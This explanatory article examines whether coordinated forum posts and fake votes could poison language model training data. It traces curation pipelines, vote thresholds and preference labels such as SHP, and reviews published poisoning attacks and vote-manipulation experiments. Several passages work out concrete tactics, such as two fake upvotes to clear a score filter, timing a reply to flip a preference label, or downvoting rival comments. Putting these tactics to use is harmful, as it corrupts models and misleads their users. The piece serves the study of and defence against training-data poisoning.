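# Coordinated manipulation of forum content as a way to poison language model training data

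## How could a forum post end up shaping a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the public web. Some of that writing comes from discussion forums, where anyone can open an account, post, and vote on other people's posts. Because forums are open, someone could use them for data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A company might want chatbots to recommend its products, or a government might want them to repeat its account of a war, and either could pay people to write forum posts and vote them up. Whether this would work depends on what happens to a post between when someone writes it and when a model trains on it.

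### How a model learns from text

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues formally define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This step doesn't check whether the text is true. If the words "the best lock for a city bike is" precede one brand name often enough in the training text, that brand becomes the likely continuation.

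Developers train a language model in three stages. Pretraining uses most of the web text and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes midtraining as continued training on a smaller, better mix of data, chosen to improve particular skills such as mathematics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labelled better and worse.

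The stages differ greatly in size. Most companies keep their figures private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything that went into its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 billion of midtraining data. For post-training, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion. A given text would therefore make up about sixty times as large a share of the midtraining data as of the pretraining data. Forum text also reaches midtraining, where 5.9% of Olmo 3's tokens are quiz questions that another language model wrote from Reddit posts and comments.

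### How a forum sorts what people write

Reddit is the forum that comes up most often in this research. It consists of many communities, called subreddits, each with its own subject. A user starts a thread with a post, and other users can comment on the post or reply to any comment, so the thread branches. Each user can vote once on each post or comment, up or down. The score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016).

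By default, Reddit puts the comments with the highest scores at the top of a thread. It ranks posts by age as well as score. *What Is Reddit?*, an academic introduction to the site, gives the example of two posts with a score of 8, where the one from half an hour ago ranks above the one from an hour ago.

Reddit also removes some content. Its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing with the state of California, describes two layers of rules. A content policy covers the whole site, and each subreddit adds its own rules, which volunteer moderators from among its users write and enforce. Moderators have a lot of content to review. Users created 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, an announcement posted by u/ailewu for the company's safety policy team.

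### The path of one comment

Suppose an employee of Brennock, a fictional bicycle lock maker, opens a Reddit account and finds a thread in which a commuter asks which lock to buy. The employee poses as a satisfied customer and writes 120 words praising the Brennock lock.

Reddit's software may remove the comment almost at once. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that, according to the company's 2026 figures, Reddit's automated systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments and revoke close to two million inauthentic votes a day. The 25,000 is a small fraction of the 12 million new items, but nobody outside Reddit can tell how many of the others should have been caught. If the software lets the comment through, a moderator may still delete it as advertising.

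Other users then vote the comment up if they find the advice useful, or down if they suspect an advertisement. Fewer people see a comment with a low score, and it may also be left out of a training set, because some dataset builders set a minimum score.

A comment that stays up and does well can reach a developer's training data in two ways. One is through a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers build many training sets, is collected this way. The crawler may never fetch the thread, or may fetch it before the comment appears. A site can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away or not to use its text for training, but a developer can ignore the request. The other way is through a licence, under which the forum gives its content directly to the developer. Sadeddine and colleagues point to such an agreement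 between Reddit and OpenAI. It is hard for outsiders to know what a licensed feed leaves out, since developers seldom publish full details of their training data.

The text then enters the curation pipeline, which turns raw pages into a training set through extraction, filtering and deduplication. Extraction converts a page's code into plain text and removes menus and other page elements, sometimes including comments. In the filtering step, *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, excluded Reddit comments that were under 500 characters or had fewer than three votes, along with anything that authors had deleted or moderators had removed. The Brennock comment is long enough at about 700 characters, but a one-line "Brennock, no contest" would have been too short.

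Filters treat a comment differently when it is part of an ordinary web page, usually keeping or discarding it with the rest of the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that current pipelines mostly judge whole documents and do not separate the main text from the comments below it.

How often a post that passes the filters appears in training also depends on its quality ranking. The Olmo 3 developers rank web text by quality and sample it unevenly. In the example they plot, they discard the lowest 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times. High-quality pages from Common Crawl also make up 22.5% of the midtraining mix, and a crawled thread that ranked well enough could be among them. The quiz questions are a more restricted route, because the developers drew them only from academically relevant subreddits, and a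 cycling forum probably would not qualify. A language model would also have reworded the comment as a multiple-choice question, which might preserve the claim about the lock but would remove the friendly tone.

A planted text's inclusion probability is the chance that it reaches the final training set. The text must survive every step, so the chances multiply. If half of all planted comments survived each of seven steps, fewer than one in a hundred would reach the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate a figure well below that for comments on ordinary web pages. Anyone who wants to poison a model through a forum therefore has to plan on posting many comments, which makes a coordinated campaign a more serious threat than one person acting alone.

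### What a poisoner wants, and what an outsider can do

The two main aims of poisoning are to plant a backdoor and to manipulate a model's beliefs. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. In the main experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. Belief manipulation uses no trigger and makes a model favour a claim, a product or a view whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues, for example, trained small models on planted text to make them prefer Citroen to Renault.

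A backdoor has no effect for ordinary users, so the usual tests of a model can miss it entirely. Anyone who asks the right question can see the effect of belief manipulation, but it may look like an opinion the model picked up from honest reviews. The two attacks also face different competition in the training data. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody else uses for a backdoor, but planted praise for Renault's rival has to compete with the large amount of text about Renault already on the web.

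The threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker, is an outsider or group of outsiders who can do what any member of the public can: open accounts, write posts and comments, and vote. The attacker cannot see which pages a crawler takes and has no access to the developer's code, data or weights. Graf and colleagues assume much the same, but also let the attacker run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it. Their attacker posts comments but does not vote, so the forum case adds the effect of votes.

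Much of the experimental work assumes the attacker can do more than this. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume someone who can already alter a fixed number of training documents at will. Their results help explain what planted text does once it is in the training set, but they don't address whether an outsider could get it there. Estimating the effect of a forum campaign requires evidence on both questions.

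### Training and retrieval

Planted text can also reach a chatbot's answers without affecting its training. Many chatbots now search the web while they answer. The software finds pages that match the user's question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the underlying distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

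If a chatbot recommends a Brennock lock to a cyclist on Tuesday because of a comment posted on Monday, the comment reached the chatbot through retrieval, and nobody has poisoned the model. The result may be just as bad for the cyclist, but retrieval and training differ in almost every other way.

A comment can influence answers through retrieval as soon as the search tool finds the page. Influence through training takes longer. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the largest of the first Olmo 3 models, and the developers had to collect and filter most of the data before that. An attacker who works through training also has to wait for the model's release to learn whether the campaign had any effect.

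When a moderator deletes a comment, it drops out of retrieved answers once the search tool detects the deletion, but a model that has already trained on the text doesn't change. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the same problem with personal information, which a model can reveal even after the person has removed it from the web. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model with poisoned pretraining data may require retraining it from scratch. Souly and colleagues had more encouraging results, finding that a backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

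The difference between retrieval and training also affects what counts as evidence. If a chatbot repeats a planted claim and links to the thread, that shows that retrieval works. To show that the model learned the claim from planted posts during training, a tester has to question it with web access turned off and rule out that it learned the claim from honest sources.

### Expired domains and timed edits

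For years, research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied what would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could make such changes and found two ways to do it.

The first attack targeted collections of captioned images. These are often too large or legally awkward to distribute whole, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the pictures from there. Domain names on such a list expire, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. They bought a few expired domains themselves, served nothing from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In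 a simulation on their own machines, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second way was to edit Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots, which were taken on a predictable schedule. A bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor quickly reverts the live page. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

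The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the domain trick on two of the image sets and found none. After they warned dataset maintainers, six datasets began to include cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal when an image has been swapped. For Wikipedia, they proposed delaying each snapshot until editors had time to clean it. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because web pages often change for innocent reasons, there is no trusted original to compare them with, and no editor oversees the whole collection.

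Forum threads share that difficulty and are easier to attack. An attacker doesn't need to buy a domain or predict when a snapshot will be taken, because a comment that moderators leave alone can stay in its thread for years while repeated crawls collect it. Threads are also part of a much larger target than an encyclopedia. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, and that the 2023 work did not follow poisoned text through extraction and filtering. For those reasons, they studied comment sections across the web. Voting makes forums a special case even among comment sections. A Wikipedia attacker had to act before the people who control quality could respond, whereas part of a forum's quality control is a vote that anyone with an account can cast, and some dataset builders rely on the vote count.

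## Which training sets draw on forums, and where do votes decide what gets in?

Some dataset builders have used forum votes as a filter, keeping only text above a minimum score. Others have used them as a label, treating the higher-scoring of two answers as the better one. Votes also affect training data indirectly, because more people see a high-scoring post and some of them quote it, copy it or link to it elsewhere. What a campaign could gain from fake votes depends on how votes affect the training set. Among training sets with published recipes, recent ones seem to rely on votes less than older ones did.

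### Votes as a filter

OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019. To find pages that people thought were worth reading, it collected those linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the points a post earns from votes. Users voted on the link, and the linked page, which could be anywhere on the web, went into the training set. Brennock could have written a page for its own website, and a link to that page would have needed only a few votes to pass this filter.

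*Dolma* cites WebText and OpenWebText, a public re-creation of it, as precedents for using votes. Its own Reddit portion consists of 378 million posts and comments that users wrote on Reddit between December 2005 and March 2023. The paper gives the size as 80 billion tokens in one place and 89 billion in another, a little under 3% of the corpus either way. The developers required comments to have at least three votes and 500 characters. They also dropped posts under 400 characters, anything over 40,000 characters, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits.

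The Dolma paper gives two reasons for its three-vote minimum on Reddit comments. Low-scoring comments are more often buried deep in a thread, and they are more likely to come from heated arguments. Neither reason concerns accuracy. "Three votes" means a score of 3, and Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a new comment starts at 1. Two upvotes from other accounts are enough to reach the minimum if nobody votes the comment down. The filter treats a score of 3 the same as a score of 3,000. It applies only to comments, so a post that starts a thread needs no votes.

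Dolma's developers also tested whether to keep threads together. They trained small models on whole threads, partial threads, and separate posts and comments, and the separate pieces gave the best results. A planted comment in Dolma would therefore reach the model without the question it answered. The Brennock comment would still make sense because it names the lock and its purpose, but the model would learn nothing about Brennock from a long reply that referred only to "this one".

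### Web crawls and the ELI5 classifier

Most of the text in recent open training sets comes from Common Crawl, and a page's vote counts can be lost before filtering. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the Common Crawl dataset DCLM, compares the text that different programs extract from a page on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Two of the programs keep the question and answer and remove most of the menus, but leave out the answer's score. FineWeb, another large set built from Common Crawl, also filters pages without using votes. In a set like this, a comment that nobody voted for can get in with the rest of its page, although Dolma's Reddit filter would have removed it.

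DCLM does make some use of votes, though, in its quality filter. The filter is a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort text into two groups, here good pages and ordinary ones. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the ordinary examples were random web pages and the good ones came from two sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and responses. The other was r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a subreddit where users ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects, with each question paired with its top-scoring answers. DCLM keeps the pages that most resemble the good examples.

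The classifier has learned to recognise forum writing. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most raise a page's rating, including "ELI5", "Question:", "Answer:" and "Edit:", which Reddit users often put before an addition to a post. A page that reads like a popular forum answer is therefore more likely to get in, regardless of its own votes.

Ettinger and colleagues trained a similar classifier for Olmo 3, adding two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. They use its ratings to decide which web pages to discard and which to repeat, so votes on one subreddit have had a small influence on what Olmo 3 learned from the whole web. Those votes would be a poor target for a campaign. The dataset they cite for the subreddit's posts, *ELI5* (2019), contains nothing posted after July 2018, so votes cast today cannot change it. Even if a developer collected new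 examples, gaming the votes would mainly affect which style of writing the classifier rates highly, and would not teach a model that Brennock locks are good.

### The Reddit questions in Olmo 3

Reddit isn't a separate source in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 76% of which comes from Common Crawl. Reddit appears by name only in midtraining, as the quiz questions described earlier. The developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 21.6 billion tokens of these questions in seven formats, and used 5.9 billion of those tokens.

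In one trial, researchers continued training one copy of a model on 10 billion tokens of web text and another on an even mix of web text and Reddit questions. The copy trained with Reddit questions scored 58.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 55.6 for the other, but it did slightly worse on mathematics. Results like this give developers a reason to keep using forum text even when they have trillions of tokens of other material.

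It is unclear whether votes helped decide which comments became questions. Ettinger and colleagues mention no minimum score, and they refer readers to a public code repository for the details needed to reproduce the dataset. They may have used every comment in the academic subreddits they drew on, or only the popular ones. If they ignored scores, fake votes would not have helped a planted comment at this step, and the choice of subreddit would have mattered much more.

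### Votes as a label

Hiring people to compare answers for preference data is slow and expensive, and a forum's users have already made millions of comparisons for free.

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford used these comparisons to build Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public set of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. The comments come from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, cars and legal advice, and both comments in a pair reply to the same post. The dataset labels the higher-scoring comment as the better one. Because early comments have more time to collect votes, the builders kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. If a comment overtakes an earlier one despite having had less exposure, users probably prefer it. (One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the timing, but the definitions of the data fields match the rule described here.)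 The post also needed a score of at least 10, and each comment at least 2.

This timing rule limits what fake votes can do. Suppose a cyclist recommends a rival's lock and the comment reaches a score of 15. A Brennock employee posts a reply an hour later, and it reaches 14. The later comment has the lower score, so SHP leaves the pair out. Two more upvotes take the Brennock comment to 16, and the pair enters the dataset with that comment labelled better. If the employee had replied first, no number of votes could have produced that label. Pushing the Brennock comment above the cyclist's would only have removed a pair in which the cyclist's comment was labelled better.

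However, one comment can appear in many pairs. The builders took up to 50 comments from each post, so a late comment that outscored all the others could be labelled the better one in 49 pairs. It would have to be in a prominent thread, because the builders started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and added similar posts found through Reddit's search.

Without a timing rule, votes can reverse a label. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains more than 10 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by which answer users "rated better". Its description doesn't mention when the answers were posted. If an honest answer has 3 upvotes and a Brennock answer has 1, the honest answer is labelled better. If five fake accounts then upvote the Brennock answer, it has 6 upvotes and gets the label instead, though neither text has changed.

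### What a reversed label does in training

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number according to how much people are likely to prefer it. If two answers receive the rewards r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises as r₁ moves above r₂. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelled preference more probable. The language model then learns to write answers that earn high rewards. A reversed label pushes the reward model toward giving higher rewards to text like the Brennock answer.

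The usual method also ignores how close the vote was. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, illustrate this with four SHP comments about cutting the sugar in recipes, which had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. The comments with 15 and 14 votes say almost the same thing, but ordinary training treats the preference between them as no less certain than the one between 101 and 9. Cho and colleagues replace that certainty with an estimate based on the vote counts v₁ and v₂:

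(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The constant c pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. The table applies the formula with c = 1 to two of their pairs and to the Brennock example. Each number is the probability that the first answer is better.

| Votes for the first and second answers | Ordinary label | Estimate from votes |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 15 and 14 | 1 | 0.52 |
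| 3 (honest) and 1 (Brennock) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 (honest) and 6 (Brennock, with five fake votes) | 0 | 0.36 |

The five fake votes change the ordinary label from 1 to 0, while the estimate moves from 0.67 to 0.36. With the formula, a campaign would need a much larger margin to have the same effect. Cho and colleagues designed the formula to improve training, not to stop manipulation. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on SHP with vote counts, its answers to a general set of questions beat those of the model before preference training 55% of the time, compared with 33% when they trained it without vote counts. On a smaller model, using vote counts improved the result by only about one percentage point.

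### How common are vote labels?

Vote labels can change how a model answers. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on SHP at Google. In 83% of test pairs, the best reward model picked the comment that Reddit users preferred. A language model trained with a reward model of this kind then beat baseline answers in 63% of comparisons judged by another language model. This research experiment doesn't show that Google used forum votes to train a product.

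According to the SHP documentation, Anthropic has also described collecting preferences from Reddit, using a different method and without releasing the data. This remark is the closest thing to evidence about a commercial developer. Public preference datasets have grown. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has between one and ten million rows and covers both Reddit and Stack Exchange.

Preference data nevertheless doesn't usually come from votes. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, describe human annotators and large language models as the standard sources of labels. They also find that labels from a small model can work better than human ones if training concentrates on the pairs where the small model is most confident. If developers can get good labels that cheaply, they have less reason to use forum votes, which have known problems.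 The SHP documentation warns that users can see a comment's score before they vote and tend to follow it, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Votes as visibility

A high score can help a comment get into training sets even when they don't use votes to select text. Reddit hides many of the lower-scoring comments in long threads until a reader loads them, so a crawler that saves only the page as it first loads may miss them. A high-scoring comment also has more readers, and some of them may repeat it in another thread or quote it on a blog, which gives the text more chances to enter a training set.

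If each page that carries the Brennock comment has an independent 1% chance of being included, the probability that at least one of ten pages gets in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The real figure would probably be lower, since similar pages tend to pass or fail the same filters.

Once one copy is in, exact copies may add little, because curation pipelines remove duplicates. Olmo 3's developers cut their web data from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. They also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the remaining pages, keeping at least one copy of each. Dolma's developers removed repeated Reddit comments, partly to get rid of "copypasta", blocks of text that users repost as a joke. Other datasets are deduplicated less thoroughly. According to *DataComp-LM*, a stricter search for near-duplicates across all of DCLM would remove 85% of its documents,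 so a widely copied comment might appear in it several times. Paraphrased copies are even harder for a duplicate search to catch.

Ettinger and colleagues note that pages with many duplicates tend to be higher quality, although their pipeline discards that information. If a developer treated the number of copies as a sign of quality, a campaign that got its text widely copied would benefit in much the same way as one that raised its posts' scores. The effect of visibility is hard to measure because copied text carries no record of the votes that brought it to people's attention.

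### How developers get forum text now

Until 2023, researchers could easily obtain Reddit's content in bulk. Dolma's Reddit data came from Pushshift, an archive that collected posts and comments and regularly released them for download. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023, two months after Dolma's Reddit data ends, and later restored it only for moderators. Copies of the older archive still circulate, but votes cast now cannot change them.

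Reddit has since begun selling access to its content, announcing licensing deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. In mid-2024 it also changed its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it. Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt, so training sets built from Common Crawl should contain few Reddit threads from after the change.

Some companies may be getting Reddit text without a licence. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped the site without permission. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, which it accused of collecting Reddit content from Google's search results. If the allegations are correct, blocking a crawler doesn't reliably keep forum text from a developer.

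Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, also sells more than 58 million questions and answers for training language models, along with "feedback signals from users and moderators" and continuous access to new material. A buyer can use the users' judgements as a filter or a label without scraping the site.

These changes make some models easier to reach than others. A comment posted on Reddit today probably has a better chance of reaching Google or OpenAI through a licence than of reaching an open dataset through Common Crawl. What happens to it after that is mostly unknown. When *Dolma* reviewed the field in 2024, the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size or origin.

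Someone running a forum campaign against a closed model would not know whether its developer used licensed posts in pretraining, in post-training or only for live search. They also would not know whether the developer received scores with the text and, if so, whether it set a minimum score, turned the scores into preference labels or ignored them. They would have to pay for votes without knowing whether the votes had any effect on the model's training.

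## How easily can votes on a forum be gamed?

A fake upvote adds one point to a score, so one or two may be enough to get a post into a training set with a low minimum score. Fake upvotes may also move a post to where more people see it, and people who see a higher score may be more inclined to upvote it too, a tendency called herding. Several teams have measured these effects by casting fake votes on live sites. Their results suggest that two or three accounts can lift an ordinary comment over a low minimum, but that fifty are too few to control a busy subreddit.

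### How score and age set a post's position

Reddit published its ranking code until 2017. In the standard "hot" order, a post with a positive score s had the value

log₁₀(s) + t / 45,000,

where t is the time of posting, in seconds from a fixed date. The post with the highest value came first. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needed ten times the score to stay level with one that was 12.5 hours newer.

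Because of the logarithm, the first few votes mattered most. Going from a score of 1 to 2 helped a post as much as being 3 hours and 46 minutes newer, while going from 100 to 101 helped as much as being about three minutes newer. One fake vote on a new Brennock post would have raised it more in the ranking than fifty fake votes after it had reached a score of 100.

Fake votes also have few real votes to outweigh. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) estimate in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see. When so few people vote, chance differences at the start can have lasting effects. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* describes an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg in which people rated posts shown in different orders. Putting the most popular posts first gave very inconsistent results, because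 small early differences in votes changed the final scores.

Reddit ranks comments differently. The default order, "best", depends on the ratio of upvotes to downvotes and compares a comment only with others at the same point in the thread. A reply with an excellent score still appears below the comment it answers, so few people will see it if few reach that comment. At the time of the experiments, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread unless a reader asked for more.

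A post's position has a large effect on how much attention it gets, though people seldom notice this. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a feed of the most active posts from across the site. Each screenshot contained ten posts, in an order that the researchers rotated between participants. Participants picked one to three posts they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced their choices.

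The researchers also hid the numbers of votes and comments from some participants, which made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against herding, because every post on r/popular is already popular, and a reader learns little from seeing that one has 9,000 points and another 14,000. The participants were also choosing what to read, and might have behaved differently when voting.

### Fake votes where position stays the same

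Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a visible score influences voters by itself. They used a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name for legal reasons. It listed comments by time, so votes changed a comment's score but not its position. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a fake upvote or downvote, left others alone, and compared what happened next. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

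The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see one without a fake vote. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. Comments with a fake upvote were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted some further downvotes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes. Taylor explains in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the two reactions cancelled out.

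A fake vote might change the result by changing who votes or how the same people vote. The researchers could check this by following individual users over time. Comments given a fake vote attracted more voting, but Taylor reports little sign that the fake votes brought in a different kind of voter. Within groups of similar users, the share of upvotes changed, which suggests that the score affected people's opinion of the comment or at least their willingness to express it.

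Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, but it makes the 25% average a poor guide to any particular forum. A thread about bicycle locks, for example, might show no herding.

### Fake votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The program cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote to count only other people's votes.

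Across 93,019 posts, a single upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a single downvote lowered it by 5%. An upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untreated one to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Few posts score that high, so these are relative increases in a very small chance, and the 24.6% is less certain than the 11% because it depends on a small part of the sample.

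Glenski and colleagues found that an upvote left the median post's final score unchanged at 2, while a downvote reduced it to 1. Upvotes raised the average score mainly by helping posts that were already going to do fairly well.

A second program did the same with the newest comment on whichever post was at the top of Reddit's "rising" list. An upvote did not clearly raise the final score on average. A downvote cut the final score by 37% and made a very high score 47% less likely. The sample size is given as 128,316 comments in the paper's introduction but 96,486 in its methods section and results table, with no explanation for the difference. Both numbers are large, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the comment results a little more cautiously than the post results.

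| | Comments on the unnamed site | Posts on Reddit | Comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 or 128,316 |
| Final score after one fake upvote | 25% higher | 11% higher | no clear change |
| Final score after one fake downvote | no clear change | 5% lower | 37% lower |

Delaying a vote made less difference than the researchers expected. For posts, a vote cast an hour late worked nearly as well as an immediate one, perhaps because many posts still had few votes by then. For comments, the effect of an upvote faded with longer delays and was gone at one hour. So a vote is early if it arrives before a post or comment has collected many others and while people are still reading it. On a slow forum, that period could last for hours.

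### Why the two experiments disagree

For comments, upvotes worked and downvotes didn't on the unnamed site, while on Reddit downvotes worked and upvotes mostly didn't. A general habit of upvoting can't explain the difference, because users of both sites upvote much more than they downvote.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* suggests that ranking is the most likely reason for the large drop after downvotes on Reddit. On the unnamed site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so other users saw it, thought the vote unfair and corrected it. On Reddit, a downvote can push a comment down its thread or out of the 200 that readers see by default, so fewer people see the comment and correct the vote.

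Friendship may also have contributed. Users of the unnamed site could mark each other as friends, and MIT News quotes the sociologist Duncan Watts describing friends who stepped in to undo downvotes. Reddit users are mostly strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments answered someone the writer had never replied to before.

The lack of a clear gain from upvotes is harder to explain. The Reddit program always chose threads that were already rising, and a new comment there could be several levels down in an argument, where one point would hardly change how many people saw it. The researchers didn't record where each comment stood, so they couldn't test this. They also delayed many of their votes, whereas Muchnik and his co-authors voted as soon as a comment appeared. The average score showed no clear gain, but a few enormous scores can distort an average. Statistical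 tests that compared the whole range of scores did find a difference between upvoted and untreated comments, so an upvote may have helped a little.

### A minimum of three points and a contest for first place

The disagreement about upvotes hardly matters for a training set with a fixed minimum score. Two fake upvotes raise a new comment to Dolma's minimum of 3 even if they influence no real users. A 25% herding effect would add only half a point to those two votes.

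Such a minimum score can even increase the share of planted text. Most comments in the Reddit experiment never received any votes, so most honest comments would fail the filter. Suppose people have written 1,000 honest comments about bicycle locks, 200 of which reach a score of 3, and Brennock has planted ten and raised each to 3 with two fake votes. The planted comments are about 1% of the total before filtering and nearly 5% (10 out of 210) afterwards. The share rises whenever planted comments pass the filter more often than honest ones.

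Fake downvotes could in principle remove honest comments from such a dataset, since a comment with 3 points needs to lose only one. Someone will probably restore that point if readers behave as they did in the experiment on the unnamed site, but the comment may never recover if they behave as they did in the Reddit experiment. Even so, a campaign would have to find and downvote a large share of the comments about rival locks, which is much more work than adding two votes to each of its own.

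In a contest for first place, like the one that decides the labels in Stanford's SHP dataset, the other comments' scores also matter. In the earlier example, a cyclist's recommendation of a rival lock finishes on 15 points and Brennock's later reply finishes on 14, too low to earn the "better" label. If the 25% gain from the unnamed site applied, one early upvote would bring the reply to about 17 and earn it the label. The Reddit results suggest that no such gain would follow, so Brennock would have to supply the extra votes itself. They also suggest that one early downvote on the cyclist's comment might leave it with about 9 points, which would give Brennock the label. Averages from such lopsided data can't predict a single thread, but they suggest that on Reddit, attacking a competing comment may be more effective than promoting one's own.

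### What a few dozen accounts can do

The random-vote experiments show how one vote affects an average post, but a real campaign would choose which posts to vote on and use many accounts. Thinkst, a consulting firm, tried this with funding from Radio Free Asia, as part of a study of how fake accounts can influence online discussion. It used 50 fake accounts on the subreddits r/netsec, a computer security forum with about 130,000 subscribers at the time, and r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million.

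On r/netsec, the researchers could easily get posts onto the front page, according to Vice. The forum's moderators identified only 20 of the 50 accounts, although many of its readers work in computer security. The researchers say in *Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Desai, Meer and Slaviero, 2014), the slides from a talk about the study, that the accounts should have been much easier to spot. The moderators did notice that something was wrong when the team began downvoting new posts in bulk, and they asked Reddit's staff for help.

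On r/worldnews, 50 accounts could not reliably put a post at the top, but they could lower a post's score, in one case from 70 points to 30. Thinkst had no randomly chosen comparison group, so its results can't show how much the votes affected each post.

Under the old ranking formula, a given number of votes had more effect on a small forum. A post with 50 points ranked level with a 1-point post that was about 21 hours newer. On a small forum where few posts reach 50 points, that was enough to lead the page for most of a day. A post with 50 points had to be 25 hours newer than a post with 5,000 to draw level with it. The number of votes the leading posts receive matters more than the number of subscribers, and a large subreddit has plenty of quiet threads where a few votes still decide the order.

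A thread's subject may also matter, because Muchnik and his co-authors found herding in politics but not in several other areas. In *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) examined this question using both kinds of thread.

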